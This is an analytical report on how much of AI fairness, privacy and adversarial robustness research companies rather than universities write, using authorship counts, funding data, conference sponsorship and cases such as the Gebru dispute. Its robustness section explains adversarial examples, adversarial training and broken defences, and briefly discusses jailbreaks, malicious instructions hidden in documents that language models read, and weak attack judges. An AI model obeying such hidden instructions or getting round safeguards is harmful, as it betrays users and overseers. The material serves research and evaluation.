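There is also little sign that the conference excludes companies. Reviewers don't see authors' names, according to *Editors’ Introduction* (Acar and Jansen, 2026), and roughly 40 of the 229 editorial board members it lists have a company affiliation.

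Most of the 56 company papers at PETS come from companies that don't build leading AI models. Google has an author on ten of them, but only one paper lists Google DeepMind or OpenAI as an affiliation, and none lists Anthropic. The others come from a wide range of companies, including Visa, Bosch, Samsung, Novartis, Cloudflare and several blockchain firms.

### Company authors cluster in cryptography

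PETS's *Conference Schedule* for 2026 groups 129 of that year's papers into sessions, so topics can be compared, although the numbers are small.

| Sessions at PETS 2026 | Papers | With a company author |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 10 | 1 |
| Membership inference | 4 | 0 |
| Web privacy, mobile apps, privacy policies, regulation | 20 | 0 |
| Cryptography, private computation and private machine learning | 30 | 8 |

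The third row roughly matches the strand on how companies handle data, and it has no company authors. This is consistent with the landmark papers and with the opening keynote, in which Franziska Roesner of the University of Washington described two decades or more of research on online tracking, ad targeting and manipulative advertisements.

Company researchers sometimes study other companies' practices. At PETS in 2025, two researchers affiliated with Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, co-wrote a paper that measured how well commercial services remove people's personal information. Brave is probably unusual, because its business depends on people worrying about their privacy.

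The largest group of company papers is about methods for computing on data without revealing it, which the landmark works above don't cover. *Homomorphic encryption*, for example, lets a server run calculations on encrypted data that it cannot read. Researchers at IBM and at SAP wrote about using encryption or related techniques to train or run models.

PETS also covers many subjects unrelated to models or training data, including internet censorship and anonymous messaging. Counting only the sessions on differential privacy, membership inference, federated learning (training one model on data that stays in several places), language models and private machine learning leaves 31 papers, of which six (19%) have a company author. The breadth of the conference may lower the company share a little, but it doesn't explain why universities write most of the papers.

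### Most of the landmark papers appeared elsewhere

A more serious problem is that PETS is a small part of the field. For *Four decades of security and privacy research*, Demir, Böttger and colleagues (2026) collected about 13,000 papers from 11 security and privacy conferences up to 2023, and only 846 came from PETS. They chose not to analyse institutions' contributions, so the paper doesn't give a company share for the other ten conferences.

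None of the four landmark papers on differential privacy and attacks appeared at PETS. Abadi et al., Shokri et al. and Carlini et al. published at large security conferences, and the 2006 paper on differential privacy appeared at a cryptography conference. Three of the four had company authors. Famous papers are an unrepresentative sample, as in fairness research, but these suggest that company work on privacy may be concentrated at venues that a PETS count misses.

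Machine learning conferences are the most important omission. Brave, for instance, presented *Confidential-DPproof* at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Companies had an author on 37% of papers at the large AI conferences in 2022. If those conferences publish as many privacy papers as PETS does, and companies have an author on the same share of them, the combined share would be about 27%. Nobody seems to have measured how many privacy papers those conferences publish or what share have a company author, so the figure for privacy research as a whole could plausibly be from the high teens to around 30%. Even at 30%, universities would still write most of the papers, but the field would look much closer to AI research in general.

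Affiliations also don't reveal who paid for the work, such as Google's ties to speakers at the American government's PrivacyCon conference.

### Why companies work on privacy

Ahmed and colleagues found that privacy and data governance attract both sectors. The PETS count is compatible with that, because two sectors can favour the same topic while one writes several times as many papers on it.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest several reasons why a company might publish responsible AI research. Publishing may earn the trust of regulators and customers. It may also build *absorptive capacity*, the ability to recognise and use knowledge produced elsewhere, because researchers who present at conferences can better understand the findings others present there. These reasons are theoretical and apply equally well to fairness research.

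Privacy research also has a legal attraction for companies. Under the European Union's data protection law, regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for serious violations. A company that can prove a limit on what its statistics reveal has something concrete to show a regulator. It is harder to show a regulator that a system is fair, because people disagree about which definition of fairness to use.

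Companies can also build the results into products. Eleven Google researchers wrote a paper for PETS in 2025 on the differential privacy of reports from Privacy Sandbox, Google's project for advertising with less tracking of individuals. At PETS in 2026, five Visa researchers presented a method for *vertical federated learning*, in which organisations that hold different information about the same people train a model together without pooling their records. A bank and a retailer could use such a method to detect fraud with data they couldn't otherwise share. The business case for this work would exist without any regulation.

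Company authors are more common in the cryptography sessions than in those on apps and tracking. This is probably because a new way to compute on encrypted data can make a company money, while a study of its own tracking can lead to a fine.

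## Who writes adversarial robustness research?

Universities probably write most adversarial robustness research as well, but the evidence is even weaker than for privacy because no one appears to have published a count of the field's papers by sector. The landmark papers show that Google researchers had a large part in the earliest robustness work on deep neural networks, and that university researchers soon wrote some of the most influential papers. The classic problem suited universities because it needs only public images and a graphics card. Research on language models costs more and depends more on companies.

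### A small change that flips the answer

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers for the brightness of each colour in each pixel, and returns a label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) got AlexNet, a well-known classifier, to label several unrelated photographs as ostriches. They typically changed each pixel by less than 1% of the range from black to white, too little for a person to notice. They called such pictures *adversarial examples*.

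Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the n numbers in a picture by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε can push every one of them in the direction that hurts most. The score then moves by

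ε × m × n

where m is the average size of the weights. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε is 8/255 and m is 0.05, the score moves by 4.8. With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, that is enough to take a classifier from 88% confidence in the right answer to 94% confidence in the wrong one. Neural networks are more complicated than this, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave similarly enough to have the same weakness.

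Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem of defending a classifier as a single objective:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. E means the average over all the pictures the model might be given. The attacker adds a change δ, chosen from a set S of allowed changes, such as those that alter no pixel value by more than 8/255.

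In the part in brackets, the attacker looks for the allowed change that increases the model's loss the most. In the outer part, the defender chooses parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. In practice, this is done by *adversarial training*, in which the computer alters each training picture in several small steps, each of which increases the loss, and then trains the model to give the altered picture its correct label.

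The objective gave researchers a shared target and a simple score, the percentage of test pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack. On CIFAR10, a public collection of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues' best model labelled 87% of ordinary pictures correctly but only 46% under their strongest attack, which left other researchers a lot to improve.

### One graphics card was enough

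Adversarial training is slower than ordinary training because it computes an attack on every picture before the model learns from it. With seven attack steps per picture, as in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 experiments, training takes roughly seven times as long.

That was still affordable. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) put the running time of Mądry and colleagues' method at about 83 hours on a single consumer graphics card. Their own version took six minutes and reached about the same accuracy under attack. Most of the saving came from general techniques for faster training and a different network. With those changes, even training with the seven-step attack took about 17 minutes. They also trained a classifier on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, in 12 hours on one machine with four graphics cards, although they allowed the attacker smaller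 changes.

Having a single card did limit what people could try. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) used a reduced version of ImageNet, with 200 categories and pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, because the researchers had one card of the same model. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist strong attacks than to label ordinary pictures, and they thanked a colleague for lending them computing power. But university laboratories ordinarily face such constraints, and nobody needed a company's data or permission.

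### The landmark papers came from both sectors

Robustness research is older than its best-known papers on deep learning. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) tested whether malicious PDF files could evade software trained to detect them. They found that the detectors were easy to evade. They also considered an attacker who can't see the detector and has to train a substitute on similar data. All eight authors worked at universities in Cagliari, Potsdam and Tübingen.

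Szegedy and colleagues' paper from the same year had both industry and academic authors. Three of the seven worked at Google, two at New York University and one at the University of Montreal, and the seventh listed both New York University and Facebook. One of the networks they tested had about a billion parameters and was trained on some ten million YouTube images. Few universities could have trained such a network in 2013. But the discovery didn't depend on having a network that large, because Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every network they studied, including small ones that recognised handwritten digits.

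Goodfellow and colleagues all worked at Google. They introduced a much faster way of generating adversarial examples, which made adversarial training practical. In one experiment on MNIST, a public dataset of handwritten digits, a network mislabelled 89.4% of altered digits before adversarial training and 17.9% after it.

The next two landmark papers came from universities. Mądry and his four coauthors worked at MIT, though Google fellowships helped support four of the five. They published their code and invited other researchers to attack their models.

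In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers accepted by the machine learning conference ICLR for 2018, nearly all of which proposed defences. To find a damaging change to an input, an attacker usually follows the *gradient*, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. Seven of the nine methods mainly made the gradient hard to compute, for example by adding randomness, and left the underlying weakness in place. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. The designers of one defence had called a stronger attack "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two methods that held up as well as its designers had claimed.

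Athalye worked at MIT, and Carlini and Wagner at the University of California, Berkeley. They could check other people's defences from outside because the papers described the methods and used public datasets. Four of the teams behind the defences had also released complete code, and Athalye and colleagues published their own versions of all the defences. Qualcomm, a chip company, paid for part of the work.

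The table applies the any-industry and author-weighted rules to these papers and to Wong and colleagues' paper on cheaper training.

| Paper | First appeared | Authors' employers | Any company author | Author-weighted company share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | 2013 | Universities of Cagliari, Potsdam and Tübingen | No | 0% |
| Szegedy and colleagues | 2013 | Google, Facebook, New York University, University of Montreal | Yes | 50% |
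| Goodfellow and colleagues | 2014 | Google | Yes | 100% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | MIT | No | 0% |
| Athalye and colleagues | 2018 | MIT, University of California, Berkeley | No | 0% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2020 | Carnegie Mellon University, Bosch | Yes | 17% |

Half of the papers have at least one company author, and one has only company authors. Six papers picked for their influence aren't enough to estimate each sector's share of the field, but they show that both sectors contributed important ideas.

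Some of the movement between sectors comes from researchers changing jobs. Goodfellow was at the University of Montreal for the 2013 paper and at Google for the 2014 one. Carlini was at Berkeley in 2018 and has since worked at Google and Anthropic. In a small field, a few such moves can change the company share of the best-known papers even if the same people are doing the research.

### A keyword that covers too much

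The closest thing to statistical evidence on sectors comes from Hagendorff and Meding, who searched machine learning conference papers for fashionable technical terms, among other things. Papers with only company authors were 11.5 percentage points more likely than papers with only university authors to contain "adversarial" or "reinforcement" (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 17.7 points), so chance is an unlikely explanation. At two of the conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, universities lagged companies by roughly two years.

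The search terms are too broad for this to show that companies led robustness research. "Adversarial" is also part of the name of *generative adversarial networks*, a technique from 2014 in which one network produces fake images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The technique was very popular in the years the search covers, 2015 to 2019, and most work on it is unrelated to resisting attacks. Hagendorff and Meding acknowledge that the word covers both topics. "Reinforcement" adds papers on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. If companies were quicker to take up either technique, that could produce the whole gap.

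Even if companies do devote a larger share of their papers to robustness than universities do, they don't necessarily write most of the robustness papers. In a made-up example, a conference accepts 100 company papers and 600 university papers, and 42% of the company papers and 30% of the university papers are about robustness. Universities then write 180 of the 222 robustness papers, or 81%.

The two-year lag roughly fits the landmark papers on deep learning, since Google's came out in 2013 and 2014 and MIT's in 2017. It doesn't fit the work of Biggio and colleagues, who were studying the problem at universities by 2013.

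### Security conferences don't fill the gap

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) is the natural place to count robustness papers, much as FAccT is for fairness and PETS is for privacy. No breakdown of SaTML papers by sector seems to be available. The LessWrong count of AI safety papers includes robustness papers only from general machine learning conferences.

More data exist on computer security as a whole, of which attacks on machine learning are a small part. Walter, Sauerwein and Woods (2026), in *Who Shares What?*, collected 9,728 abstracts of talks given from 2014 to 2022 at four academic and six industry conferences, and found that few people speak at both kinds. However, they classified talks by conference, not by the speaker's employer, so a Google researcher's paper at an academic conference counts as academic.

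Their data do point to a weakness in any count of papers. More than half of the abstracts (5,639) came from industry conferences such as Black Hat and DEF CON, where speakers don't consistently publish a paper to go with the talk. If company researchers who attack machine learning systems behave like other security researchers, some of their work never appears in the academic literature.

EURECOM's *System Security Circus* (2022) ranks institutions by the number of papers they published at four leading academic security conferences. The top three in 2022 were CISPA (a German public research centre), ETH Zurich and Tsinghua University. This is weak evidence about sectors, because the dataset includes 1,392 affiliations and EURECOM doesn't total the companies among them. Only about a third of the accepted papers had authors from just one institution, and that much collaboration would inflate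 the share of papers with at least one industry author.

The leading security conferences published 325 papers in 2016 and 1,221 in 2025, and the number of authors rose from 1,124 to 4,547 (Payer, 2026, *An overview of the Systems Circus*). The number of company papers on security could therefore have nearly quadrupled even if companies' share of papers stayed the same.

Without a count, the best guess is probably that about 35% of classic robustness papers have a company author, the same share as for AI in general. A fifth, the figure for fairness, seems less likely. Robustness is a technical subject, and much of the research appears at general machine learning conferences, where companies publish more than at the specialist conferences on fairness and privacy. ICLR alone accepted about a dozen papers on defences for 2018. Companies also have less reason to avoid studying robustness than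 to avoid studying how they track their customers. This evidence is indirect, and the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

### Language models make outsiders more dependent

Much of the field has since moved from image classifiers to language models. Researchers now study, for example, jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in documents that an AI system reads. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, argues that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Most parts of the min-max objective illustrate this difficulty.

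The loss L was simple to define when a model could only give a right or a wrong label, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and many such judges count anything other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the answer is harmless. If a company blocks answers with a filter that resembles the judge, the defence can score almost perfectly and still let through harmful answers that the judge misses.

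Researchers could limit the set S of allowed changes to pictures by agreeing to change no pixel by more than a fixed amount, which let them compare defences on equal terms. With language models, they almost always let the attacker write anything, because any text might lead to a harmful answer. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model.

The attacker's maximisation is also harder for language models. Automated methods found worse failures than people could in image models, but Rando and colleagues report that skilled people did better than automated methods on language models. A thorough evaluation may therefore need a team of experts as well as automated attacks.

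The biggest change for universities is reduced access to model parameters. Anyone could download or train the earlier image classifiers, but many influential language models are closed. Their developers also update them without notice, so a researcher may be unable to repeat an experiment a month later. Outsiders usually test a whole product, including the filters around the model, so they can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped an attack.

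Training models has become far more expensive. Wong and colleagues trained a model in six minutes on one GPU, but Rando and colleagues note that a single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Researchers studying the effects of tampered training data, for example, would ideally do two such runs, one on clean data and one on tampered data.

These obstacles don't affect all the work equally. A university group can send prompts to a commercial chatbot fairly cheaply. It can also inspect or modify an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack succeeds. Universities are therefore probably better placed to find faults in the leading models than to show that a defence for them works.

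Rando and colleagues consider several replies to their argument, including that the field has moved from toy problems to real security and that newer models are harder to attack. They grant that ordinary failures may have become rarer but think that protection against the worst attacks has barely improved. They also accept that companies protect users by combining several defences and keeping the details private, though this prevents outsiders from testing those defences rigorously. This last point seems the most important for authorship, because a company can make its product safer and independent research harder at the same time.

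Their paper is itself a mixed paper. Two of the four authors list Anthropic and two list ETH Zurich, so the author-weighted company share is 50%. That figure is slightly uncertain because Rando lists Anthropic as his employer but gives an ETH Zurich email address. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich also helped write two of the test suites the paper cites: JailbreakBench, for jailbreaks, and AgentDojo, for AI systems that use tools. University researchers are therefore still helping to build the tests for language models. Joint work can combine a company's access with outside expertise, but these few examples don't show that most leading evaluations are mixed papers.

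Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding study narrower problems with formal definitions, like the one the pixel limit once provided. They suggest, for instance, limiting how many words of a prompt an attacker may change. University groups could study many such problems on open-weight models without a company's help. So far the field has largely avoided such artificial limits, preferring to study attackers who can do whatever a real one could.

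## How much do companies shape the papers that universities publish?

Companies have some influence over a sizeable minority of university papers, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that universities write most of the research. At large AI conferences, about 10% of papers name a company as a funder. At three machine learning conferences, 15–20% of papers with only university authors mention a company in their acknowledgements. In fairness research, 81% of papers have no company author. If similar rates hold there, 65–73% have neither a company author nor company support.

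The effect of this support on the research is much harder to measure. Companies also sponsor conferences, release the models and datasets that academics use, and control what their employees publish with university colleagues.

### Company money in university research

An affiliation shows who employs an author, but not who pays for the work. For example, the robustness papers by Mądry and colleagues and by Athalye and colleagues count as purely academic, although companies helped fund both.

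*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) is the best-known evidence on funding, and compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants or awards from any of 14 large technology companies, and also for wider financial ties, including PhD fellowships, internships and consulting. The "ethics" group in the table is the professors with at least one paper on AI ethics or AI's effects on society between January 2015 and April 2020.

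| Professors | Number | Funded / not funded / unknown | Funded, as a share of those known | Any financial tie, as a share of those known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 / 72 / 118 | 52% | 84% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 / 35 / 52 | 58% | 88% |
| Ethics | 49 | 19 / 14 / 16 | 58% | 97% |

The 58% figure for ethics leaves out 16 professors whose websites gave too little information. The true figure is between 39% and 71%, depending on how many of them had company funding. The figure for AI professors in general is also 58%, so there is little sign that companies fund ethics researchers more often than their colleagues.

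The 97% figure is less worrying than it sounds because it counts even a professor who did one summer internship at Microsoft as a student. Mohamed Abdalla, who once interned at Google, would count too. The data don't show how much money anyone received or which papers it supported. All four universities are also elite and probably attract more company money than most.

Counting papers is more useful for correcting an authorship share. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) used funding information that the Scopus publication database extracts from acknowledgements. At ten leading AI conferences, the share of papers with company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Of 49,811 papers from 2018 to 2022, 4,801 (about 10%) had company funding, 51% had only public or nonprofit funding, and 40% listed no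 funding.

These figures are probably too low, because authors sometimes forget to mention a funder and Scopus makes errors. One person also decided which of the larger funders were companies. The 10% can include papers with company authors, which an affiliation count already assigns to industry.

Hagendorff and Meding avoided that overlap by looking only at papers with no company author. They searched the acknowledgements for company names and found one in roughly 15–20% of these papers at NeurIPS, ICML and CVPR from 2015 to 2019. The share showed no significant trend. This method can overstate funding, since thanking a friend at Google for comments counts as much as thanking Google for a grant. It can also miss support, because about a fifth of the academic papers had no acknowledgements section that the software could read.

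Only three of the more than 10,000 papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement, so readers had little help in judging these ties at the time. NeurIPS began requiring authors to disclose their funding in 2020.

Ties can be much more common at a single event. In 2016, The Intercept examined PrivacyCon, a conference where privacy researchers present their work to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Thirteen of the 19 papers had authors with financial ties to Google, and 23 of the 41 speakers had such ties. Only two papers disclosed a tie. The concern here was that regulators might take the research as independent advice.

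Some of the researchers objected that the count misrepresented their work. Serge Egelman of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley said that Google's grants were unrestricted gifts to institutions and gave the company no control over publication. Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University argued that a paper should list only its own funders, since naming others would be misleading. That rule is reasonable for acknowledgements, but it would leave a regulator unaware that a speaker's previous project had received several hundred thousand dollars from Google.

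The count of ties also involves a conflict of interest. The Intercept, which drew attention to the Google Transparency Project's report, disclosed that the project's parent organisation had received money from Oracle, a Google rival.

### Who pays for the conferences

Companies can also influence a field by sponsoring its conferences and having their employees help run them. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) argue that this has happened at FAccT, the main fairness conference. They think company involvement pushes the conference towards technical fixes and away from the people whom algorithms harm, and lends the companies respectability.

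Their main example is a 2021 FAccT paper that audited hiring software from Pymetrics. The software scores job applicants by how closely their results on a set of tasks resemble those of an employer's successful staff. The auditors found that it met the "four-fifths" guideline in American employment law, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. For example, if 50% of the men pass, at least 40% of the women should.

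Pymetrics paid the Northeastern University team that audited its software, and it set the scope of the audit. Four of the resulting paper's eight authors worked at the company, including its chief executive. The company later advertised its product as "independently audited". Young and colleagues doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed the audit.

The auditors disclosed these arrangements in the published paper and stated that Pymetrics had not altered their methods or results. They also saw source code that outsiders normally can't see. Young and colleagues acknowledge a social relationship with the founder of a Pymetrics competitor. The case shows how a company can use a conference's reputation, but one paper isn't enough to show that sponsorship affects which papers FAccT accepts. A count based on affiliations would classify this paper as mixed, not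 independent, because it has company authors.

FAccT responded to criticism from its members by commissioning a review. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) reports that the 2022 conference raised $365,000 from sponsors, 71% of it from companies, and that sponsorship covered nearly half of the conference's costs. Registration fees brought in $187,000, about $200,000 less than the cost of essentials. Sponsorship also helped pay for travel grants and lower fees, so refusing it could have excluded some of the students and activists the critics wanted to include.

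The conference's steering committee rejected Google and Meta as sponsors in 2022, though it accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google. Of the committee's 72 members, 18 had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences, including seven with ties to Microsoft. Barocas, who worked at Microsoft Research, noted his own conflict of interest in the review.

FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* gives sponsors no say over papers, speakers or committees. Their money goes into a common fund, and accepting it does not imply endorsement of the sponsor. The executive committee approves sponsors, and two objections from the steering committee trigger a vote. The policy omits some of the review's stronger proposals, such as limiting any one sponsor to 20% of sponsorship income.

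These rules make it hard for a sponsor to buy a place in the programme. They can't do much about self-censorship or research funding, which was outside the review's scope. Companies could therefore have a larger role in running FAccT than in writing its papers, of which they account for only about a fifth.

### Models and datasets made by companies

A university team with no company funding may still build on a company's work. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) measured this for natural language processing in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, using a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference in the field. They recorded the models and datasets each paper used and the earlier results it tried to beat.

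Of the 100 papers, 87 used at least one pre-trained model, a model already trained on a large amount of text. The share was almost the same among papers with only academic authors (43 of 50). Companies helped develop nearly all such models. Among the cited works published in 2022, most of the models, datasets and best previous results had a company author.

Aitken and colleagues compare this with the 13.3% of papers in the field's main archive that had company authors that year, and conclude that researchers cite company work at over three times the expected rate. But that baseline is probably too low, because the archive includes many smaller venues. In the sample, 44% of the EMNLP papers had a company author, so it would not be surprising if a small majority of citations went to company work. The finding that almost everyone uses pre-trained models is stronger evidence of dependence on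 companies.

Using a company's model doesn't give the company control over the conclusions. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, used OpenAI's GPT-2 to show that language models leak personal information. Companies have more influence over which questions are practical to study, because they choose what to release. Aitken and colleagues say that their results don't prove capture.

For research on company practices, access to employees can matter as much as access to models. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle responsible AI, of which 87% had an academic author and about 20% had a company author. The studies usually rely on talking to the people who do the work. Young and colleagues note that confidentiality agreements can stop employees from taking part and limit what researchers may publish, so companies can restrict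 this literature without writing or funding it.

### When a company employs the author

Companies have the most direct control over papers by their own staff. Most company papers in fairness research have university coauthors, so when a company delays or blocks a paper, it often affects academics too.

The best-known case is Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, a coauthor of *Gender Shades* who later co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she wrote a paper with other Google employees and outside academics, including Emily Bender of the University of Washington. MIT Technology Review (2020) obtained a draft, which described the risks of large language models, a technology central to Google's business.

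Gebru and Google agree that the company asked her to withdraw the paper, but they disagree about much else. Gebru told the Los Angeles Times that Google wanted her either to retract the paper or to remove Google employees' names from it (*Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity*, 2020). According to AI News (2021), Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the team had shared the paper only a day before the deadline, although internal review takes two weeks.

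Gebru and Dean also disagree about whether Google fired her. According to Fortune (2020), Gebru said she lost her job over an email to colleagues that criticised the company's record on diversity, while Dean said she had offered to resign and Google had accepted. Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* quotes a manager's email that partly fits both accounts. The manager accepted the resignation but ended Gebru's employment sooner than she had proposed because of her email to colleagues.

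*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* appeared at FAccT in 2021. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* gives the paper's four listed authors, one of them under the joke name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The draft had seven authors, five of them at Google, so counting affiliations on the published version would miss some of the company employees who had worked on it. Google could not stop publication, but the dispute probably made other employees more cautious. Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, also lost her position.

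Some evidence points to more routine control. Abdalla and Abdalla cite press reports that Google told researchers, in internal documents, to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff before publishing on certain topics. A company might defend such reviews as a way to catch errors and protect confidential information. Outsiders can't tell how often reviewers ask for corrections and how often they remove criticism.

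Companies can also close the teams that write the papers. Twitter cut most of its machine learning ethics team in the layoffs of November 2022. Microsoft disbanded its ethics and society team in early 2023, but said it was investing more in responsible AI elsewhere in the company. Meta broke up its responsible AI team later that year and moved most of its members to work on generative AI, saying this would bring their expertise closer to its products. Even if these explanations are true, researchers who join product teams usually have less time to publish. Such cuts lower companies' share of fairness papers but don't make university research more independent.

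### Does the money change the findings?

Funding doesn't always change what researchers conclude, and several people at PrivacyCon had good evidence that it hadn't changed their conclusions. Nick Feamster of Princeton had received over $1.5 million in research support from Google, but presented security flaws in Google's Nest thermostat. Roxana Geambasu of Columbia, who disclosed her Google funding, presented data that contradicted the company's claims about targeted advertising. Companies also tend to fund researchers who are already successful, so differences between funded and unfunded work may predate the funding.

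Medicine, on the other hand, has a large body of evidence of sponsor bias. Young and colleagues cite reviews finding that company-sponsored drug trials are more likely to favour the sponsor's product, even when the methods are sound. Selective publication and generous interpretation are enough to produce the bias. This is a worrying precedent for audits like the Pymetrics one, where a company pays for a verdict on its product. It is less relevant to a new definition of fairness or a proof about privacy, because there is no product to favour and other researchers can check the work.

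Companies seem more likely to influence which topics university researchers choose than what results they report. The closest evidence is from another field, social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) finds that half of this research in top journals has ties to industry through funding, collaboration or employment, most of them undisclosed. Research with ties is less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features, where findings could be most awkward for the companies. But this is a correlation, and researchers who already preferred other subjects may have been more willing to work with companies.

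In AI, there are only faint signs that company involvement goes with narrower research interests. Gnewuch and colleagues find that company-funded papers make 77% of their citations to ten fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded ones. Hagendorff and Meding find that company papers mention social impact about as often as academic ones, which also suggests no large difference, though a paper can mention social impact without examining it in any depth.

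Better evidence would separate the effect of company money from differences in the kind of researcher who gets it. A study could follow academics who narrowly won or narrowly missed a company grant and see whether their topics diverge. Readers who don't know the funding could judge how favourable each paper is to the funder. For audits, researchers could register their plans in advance, so that unfavourable results couldn't go unpublished without anyone noticing. Aitken and colleagues suggest comparing periods or subfields with more and less company involvement. Nobody seems to have run such tests in fairness, privacy or robustness, so the lack of proof that funding distorts these fields is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

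### The university share without company-funded papers

The table shows estimates of how much company funding could affect the authorship figures. It starts with the share of papers that have no company author, then moves 10%, 15% or 20% of those papers out of the university column. The 10% rate comes from Gnewuch and colleagues, and the 15% and 20% rates come from Hagendorff and Meding.

| Papers | No company author | If companies supported 10% of these | If 15% | If 20% |
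|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness: three specialist conferences, 2018–2022 | 81% | 73% | 69% | 65% |
| Privacy: PETS, 2025–2026 | 83% | 75% | 71% | 66% |
| AI in general, 2025 | 65% | 58% | 55% | 52% |

For fairness, for example, 81% × (1 − 0.20) = 65%. There is no separate count for robustness, but the last row applies if its company share is close to that of AI in general. Papers with no company involvement are the majority in every case, though only narrowly in the last.

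The main weakness is that the funding rates come from general AI conferences. Lawyers and philosophers at FAccT may receive less company money than machine learning researchers do, while privacy researchers may receive more. FAccT introduced more detailed funding disclosures in 2022, so someone could now replace the assumed rate for fairness with a real count.

A stricter definition of independence, which excludes any paper whose senior author has ever received company funding, lowers the share of independent fairness papers from 81% to 34%. This assumes that Abdalla and Abdalla's 58% applies to all the fairness papers without a company author. The share was similar at PrivacyCon, where six of 19 papers (32%) had no author with ties to Google. But the stricter definition excludes Feamster's work on the Nest thermostat, so it is a poor measure of which papers a company has shaped.

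There is also a case for raising the figure. Yamauchi and Katsurai find that about 80% of the mixed papers at AAAI and IJCAI have a university researcher as first author, usually the person who did most of the writing. At least 13% of the fairness papers are mixed. If about 80% of those also have a university first author, universities led about 91% of fairness papers, including some that companies helped to write or fund.

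## Why did universities keep a large share of these three fields?

Universities probably kept a large share of fairness and privacy research because companies gain less from publishing on these topics than on most others in AI, and because some of the findings would embarrass companies. Cheap experiments and public data helped universities take part, but they don't explain why companies held back. Nobody has isolated the causes, so this is partly guesswork. Adversarial robustness may need no special explanation, since companies' share there is probably close to their share of AI research as a whole.

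There are at least six plausible causes, and each makes a prediction:

- If low computing costs matter, companies' share should rise with the cost of a typical experiment.
- If public materials matter, universities should do best where they can study open datasets, small models, laws, or products that anyone can observe from outside.
- If formal problems matter, universities should do best where a proof counts as a result.
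- If outsiders find it easier to criticise companies, company authors should be rarest on topics where the findings could embarrass an employer.
- If companies gain little from publishing, their authors should appear mainly where research feeds into products.
- If what matters is that universities have more students and more reason to publish, they should write most papers in every field, and by a similar margin.

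### How much is there to explain?

Academia produces more than half of AI publications in each of the United States, China and Europe, according to Stanford HAI, so a university majority in fairness, privacy or robustness is unsurprising. Companies, however, have an author on unusually few fairness and privacy papers, about 19% at the fairness conferences and 17% at PETS, compared with roughly 35% in AI generally.

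That is a big gap. In a field with 35 papers that have a company author and 65 that don't, companies would have to write 15 papers instead of 35, or universities about 150 instead of 65, to bring the company share down to 19%.

Some of the gap may come from the choice of venue, because FAccT and PETS are specialised and company authors may be less common at specialised venues. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, classified the affiliations on 58,687 papers about natural language processing. Companies had an author on 35% of the papers at EMNLP, a large conference, but on only 18% at the field's workshops, which are smaller and more specialised.

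The mix of disciplines could matter just as much. About 40% of FAccT papers are in law, the humanities, social sciences or arts, and companies employ few researchers in those subjects. If none of those papers had a company author and the usual 35% of the rest did, the overall share would be 0.6 × 35% = 21%, which is almost exactly the observed figure. The assumption that none did is too strong, but the calculation shows that a low share doesn't have to mean that companies avoid the subject.

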